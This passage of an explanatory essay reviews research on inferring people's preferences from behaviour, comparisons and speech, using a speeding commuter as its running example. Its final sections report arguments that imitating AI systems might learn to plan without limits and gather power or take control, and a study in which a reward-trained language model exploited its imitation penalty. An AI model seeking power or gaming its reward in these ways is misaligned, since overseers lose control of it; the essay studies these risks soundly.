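People also reveal something about their preferences by how they choose to give feedback. A passenger who grabs the wheel could have spoken instead, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that a robot can learn from this "meta-choice".

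### Robots that learn from both

Researchers have tested combinations of evidence mostly on robot arms and simulated cars. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) started with demonstrations and then asked people which of two robot movements they preferred. The paper cites Basu and colleagues' finding that people want a car to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves. A comparison lets people judge the ride they would get, instead of recording how they drive. Their answers are stated preferences, but about behaviour they have just watched.

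A comparison between two movements provides at most one bit of information, so learning from comparisons alone is slow. In simulations, one demonstration followed by ten comparisons taught the learner as much as comparisons alone did after 30 in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in a robot arm reaching task.

Palan and colleagues then had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used both IRL with five demonstrations and a combined method with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants thought the robot did the task better with the combined method, and said they would rather use it again (p = 0.0201 for both). They did not rate it as easier (p = 0.297), and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question. With IRL, the robot sometimes didn't reach for the target at all, because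 it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block.

This is good evidence that comparisons can correct for poor demonstrations, but these demonstrations were poor mainly because people found it hard to steer a robot arm from a keyboard. Commuters already know how to drive, so their demonstrations mislead for other reasons.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) developed the method further in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. They proved that a robot learns most by collecting demonstrations before it asks questions, since it can then aim the questions at whatever the demonstrations left unclear. Jeon and colleagues had found that the same order worked best in their simulations. In the simulated arm task, however, starting with three demonstrations worked less well than starting with one, because the demonstrations were of low quality and pulled the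 learner further from the true reward.

Bıyık and colleagues also had to decide how far to trust each source. In most of their experiments, they set β to 0.02 for demonstrations and to 1 for comparisons. A demonstration can still be very informative at that setting because it picks out one movement from a huge number of alternatives. But the researchers chose 0.02 themselves, so their results don't show how reliable people's behavior is compared with their answers.

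People can answer some questions more reliably than others. A learner that chooses questions only to halve its uncertainty might ask whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph, which no passenger could answer. Bıyık and colleagues instead chose informative questions that the person could probably answer with confidence. Participants found these easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). An engineer questioning the commuter would do better to show rides at 50 and 60 mph than at 54 and 55.

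Two projects at MIT use ordinary speech. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combined spoken remarks with physical corrections, such as a tug on the steering wheel. If a driver steers away from a traffic cone, the car also leaves its lane and may approach a puddle, so the movement alone doesn't tell the car which of these the driver cared about. A language model reads the remark, picks out the relevant features and estimates how much each weight should change. The robot then updates each weight by

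change = [σ²/(Λσ² + 1)] × (change in the feature caused by the correction) + [1/(Λσ² + 1)] × (change suggested by the words)

Λ measures how firmly the robot holds to its current weight, and σ² measures its uncertainty about the words. When Λ is 1 and σ² is 0.25, the correction gets a factor of 0.2 and the words get 0.8. Raising σ² to 4 reverses these factors. "Stay away from the cones" leads to a low σ², and a vague "Stay away!" leads to a higher one.

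On a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.076 with this method and 0.594 with corrections alone. The method's accuracy came mostly from the words. On a more crowded road, a version that left the correction out of the update did just as well, although its language model still had access to what the correction had changed. The corrections mattered more when 15 non-experts used a steering wheel and spoke freely, often saying things like "move to the right lane" that matched none of the robot's features. In that study, the full method had a lower error than either words (p = 0.015) or corrections (p = 0.040) alone.

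The σ² in this method depends on how precisely the words specify a change, not on whether the speaker means them. "I keep to the limit" is very clear, so the method would give it a lot of weight even if the driver said it only to impress.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used language more modestly, to tell the learner what to ignore. A robot arm carried a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model listed which of 19 measurements were relevant. Training then penalised the learner whenever a change in an irrelevant measurement altered its reward. The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that simply received the instruction as an input. When the instruction was vague, a language model inferred the intended meaning by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path, and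 was right 76.4% of the time.

The same idea could help with the commuter on other roads, where a reward for driving at 55 km/h and one for driving 5 km/h over the limit lead to different speeds. If the driver says "I go by the signs", the learner can infer that the posted limit matters and drop the reward for a fixed 55 km/h. The statement is useful even if the driver doesn't obey the signs, because the learner gets how far over the limit the driver goes from the log.

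In all the experiments that combined words or comparisons with demonstrations or corrections, the researchers assigned the goal or simulated a person who had one. The words and actions therefore served the same goal, and each supplied information the other lacked. Because nobody stated a preference that differed from what they wanted, these experiments don't show which source a learner should follow when the two conflict.

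### Whether talk is cheap

Economists in the revealed-preference tradition usually trust what people do over what they say, because they think people show what matters to them by what they give up for it. A driver gives up nothing by praising the speed limit, whereas speeding risks a fine, and obeying the limit with an impatient driver behind takes some nerve. If praise is so easy that drivers who value 55 say "50 is right" as often as those who value 50, the statement leaves the probability in the calculation above at 0.50.

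The best objection is that statements can be informative even when the speaker gives up nothing by making them, as long as the speaker has no reason to mislead. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such statements can carry information if the speaker's and the listener's interests are close enough. Owners have little reason to mislead when they tell their own cars how to drive, but politicians have strong reasons to mislead when they tell voters how they themselves drive.

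People's choices can also be inconsistent. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments on decisions under uncertainty in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference can't explain. A learner can't rely on these people's conduct to reveal a consistent preference.

Some actions support what a driver says. Suppose 10% of drivers who value 50 would pay for a device that stops the car from exceeding the limit, and 1% of those who value 55 would. A driver who buys one then has a 0.91 probability of valuing 50, even if the log shows speeding on 80% of earlier drives. An engineer who doubts what drivers say should look for acts like this one, which require some sacrifice and bear directly on the driver's attitude to speeding.

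The economist Amartya Sen argued that a choice reveals a preference only given assumptions about what the person believes and why they act. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he distinguished sympathy from commitment. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you ill, trying to stop it is sympathy, because you act partly for your own sake. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to help stop it, that is commitment. People who act on commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for themselves, so their choices are a poor measure of their welfare.

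A driver might enjoy driving at 60 but keep to 50 out of respect for the law. IRL with speed as its only feature would infer that the driver prefers 50. On a road with no limit, a car with that reward would still drive at 50, even though the driver would rather go 60. Asking the driver why they keep to 50 would prevent the mistake.

An economist can reply by defining "preference" to include every reason for acting, including commitments. A well-informed person's choices then reveal their preferences almost by definition, but satisfying those preferences no longer has to make the person better off. Sen's argument is also of limited help to the commuter, because a commitment in Sen's sense changes what people do, and someone who breaks the speed limit on 80% of drives can't cite the speeding as evidence of a commitment to obey it.

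Sen also pointed out that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them, which affects what they say as much as what they do. A courier who has only ever been paid by the parcel may drive fast, enjoy it and sincerely recommend it. The courier's statements and conduct agree, but both may reflect the pay scheme.

### Allowing for faults in conduct

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, including speech, so what the driver says also counts as evidence. But people's actions don't always match what they want. Russell gives the example of the Go champion Lee Sedol, who made losing moves against the program AlphaGo although he did not want to lose. To infer what he wanted, a machine has to consider which moves a player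 would make if he wanted to win but couldn't see every consequence. Uncertainty is also useful in practice, because a car that isn't sure whether its owner wants 50 or 55 has a reason to ask and to accept correction.

The main objection is that a machine can model the faults in someone's behaviour only if it can recognise them, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, behaviour alone is never enough to identify them. Unlike Go, where the rules define winning, the commuter's drive to work has no standard of success that everybody accepts, so an engineer or the driver has to supply assumptions about what counts as a fault.

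A machine could also correctly infer preferences that it shouldn't serve. In Russell's example, Alice is envious and proud, so she is happier when Bob is worse off. If Bob feels the same way about Alice and the machine adds up both their utilities, the envy and pride terms cancel, because whatever Alice gains from being ahead, Bob loses from being behind. The machine then has no reason to help either of them stay ahead. But if it served only Alice, learning her preferences more accurately would make it better at holding Bob back.

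Armstrong looks for the missing assumptions in how people react to their own behaviour. He suggests that people carry a model of their own values and use much the same model to interpret others, which is why they mostly agree about what counts as a mistake. Someone who lies about their values may hesitate or grimace as they would when lying about a fact. Armstrong therefore proposes training an AI to detect lies about facts and then applying it to statements about values. If the driver shows signs of lying when saying "I keep to the limit because it's right", the machine should discount the statement. If the driver seems sincere, the machine has some reason to treat the speeding as behaviour the driver doesn't endorse.

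The proposal assumes, as Armstrong says, that lying about values resembles lying about facts. Its greater weakness is that it might detect deliberate social desirability bias but would miss self-deception, because people who are wrong about themselves aren't lying. The nurses who estimated their hand hygiene at 95% probably believed it. Someone who sincerely believes they are kind to animals, and doesn't notice when they aren't, would pass the test as easily as someone who really is kind to them.

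An engineer can make self-deception a little harder by asking about trade-offs. Almost anyone can say that they value safety, but if a driver has to say how many minutes a day they would give up for it, the engineer can compare the answer with the log.

### Norms for the job

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that a machine should aim at anyone's preferences, stated or revealed. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons as situations arise, so preferences shift with context. They also argue that some choices involve values a person can't weigh on one scale. A learned reward can be adequate for a narrow task such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade time against comfort. For anything broader, they think a machine should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have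 negotiated and agreed on.

They point out that developers already do something like this. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and may not want the answer themselves. Their ratings are evidence about a standard, though developers describe the method as learning human preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a good general-purpose assistant. It would not assume it knows what a person wants, or carry a preference over from one setting to another without good reason. It would help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It would respect the values behind a request and the interests of other people, and might refuse to harm someone even if its user asked it to.

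A commuter's true preferences matter when a self-driving car chooses music or a route, but its speed in a residential street also concerns the people who live there, so the question is less about whether the commuter truly likes 55. Engineers can train a car on road rules directly, as Dagda and colleagues did with parts of the Highway Code. Training a language model on documents that describe good conduct is a similar approach.

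But the machine or its designers still have to find out what the norms are, and the norms people state can also differ from the ones they follow. The written speed limit on the commuter's road is 50. If most drivers go 55, the police ignore it and passengers complain about anything slower, the norm in practice is nearer 55. Negotiation would help only if people argued for the rule they were willing to live with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many existing social norms are oppressive, so inferring norms from conduct is no safer than inferring preferences from it. Li adds that negotiation puts the burden on communities to state their values, and those with fewer resources for organising may end up with machines that suit them less well.

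Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, has a more troubling doubt about statements. In *Morality is Scary* (2021), Dai worries that for most people morality consists largely of status games, in which groups award standing to those who profess and enforce the approved views. If so, reflecting on their values may not bring people closer to what they would want after careful thought, and may only make them more extreme in whatever their group rewards. A machine that learned from moral statements would then learn what people say to gain status, much as a machine that learns from a showy driver learns to show off.

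Anonymity wouldn't solve this problem, because people can come to sincerely believe the views that first earned them respect. The best reply is that the origin of a belief doesn't determine whether it is true or whether people act on it. Some ethicists may have condemned eating meat because their colleagues admired the view, but they were still less likely than other ethicists to eat it. Competition for status can also reward worthwhile things, such as returning students' e-mails. Dai's worry is a good reason to distrust moral statements that win the speaker approval without any sacrifice. It is a weaker reason to distrust someone who holds an unpopular view and suffers for it, although some groups award status for that too.

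### Whether copying people is safe

Another argument for following conduct doesn't depend on whether conduct reveals what people value. A machine that only imitates people may be safer than one that pursues a goal, because people's conduct, though flawed, stays within familiar limits. In the driver example, a clone goes 60 at most, while a car that optimises a reward for speed alone goes as fast as its engine allows.

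Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this argument to human extinction. They observe that "no human has ever gained total control over humanity". Very few people would accept extinction if they did gain such control. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very badly in both respects, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate them well. They conclude that anyone who predicts such an outcome needs an especially careful argument.

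David Krueger had offered a contrary argument in the 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. People plan, so a flexible program that learns to predict their decisions will probably learn to plan too, but it is unlikely to plan exactly as they do. A person might plan only a few years ahead and settle for a good enough result, while the program might learn to plan without either limit. Such a planner could have reason to gather power, because power helps with most goals. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered, and acknowledged that small mistakes in copying may be harmless and that engineers could choose models that can't plan in this way.

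Cohen and Hutter reply that unlimited planning doesn't fit the data. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is trying hard, but isn't taking over the world to make sure the paper succeeds. A program that attributed unlimited planning to people would predict their behaviour badly, and training would correct it. The program could instead attribute human-level planning to people in most situations and unlimited planning in a few, but that would be a more complicated explanation of the same data.

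This reply is persuasive for a fully trained imitator in situations like those in its data, but less so for one still in training. A neural network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning, and until it did, it would plan better than the people it is meant to imitate. The danger then depends on whether anyone lets the half-trained network act.

Cohen and Hutter's argument is also less persuasive about powers that no person has had. The records contain nobody who could have taken over the world and declined, so they don't show what people would do with the opportunity, and some would surely take it. The argument is therefore strongest if imitation doesn't give machines abilities far beyond those of their demonstrators. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect a pure imitator to surpass the people it copies, and describes this as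 the method's main drawback. Chess models have outplayed the people they learned from because they filtered out those people's blunders, but the improvement soon stopped.

Developers train most of today's leading language models first to imitate people and then with rewards. A common safeguard is to penalise the model for departing from the original imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how this can fail. In an unfamiliar situation, a sensible imitator is uncertain what a person would do, so it gives some probability even to acts that no demonstrator would choose, especially simple ones. The penalty for following a plan with certainty is the natural logarithm of one over the probability that the imitator gave it. If the imitator gave a bad plan a probability of one in 1,000, the penalty is only 6.9, and a large enough reward outweighs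 it.

Cohen and colleagues prove that a plan earning nearly the highest possible reward can incur only a small penalty, however cautious the demonstrators were. More demonstrations help very little, because new, simple situations keep occurring. When they trained a language model with rewards in this way, it exploited the imitator's uncertainty, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. Hutter co-wrote both papers, which are consistent because one is about imitation and the other is about optimising a reward on top of it.

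As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives formal limits on the errors of such an imitator in a world that never resets, but the ideal version requires too much computation to run, so nobody has been able to test the remedy in practice. Asking for help also wouldn't correct the commuter's speeding, because after enough drives on the 50 km/h road, the imitator would be sure how the driver behaves there and would have no reason to ask whether the driver approves of speeding.
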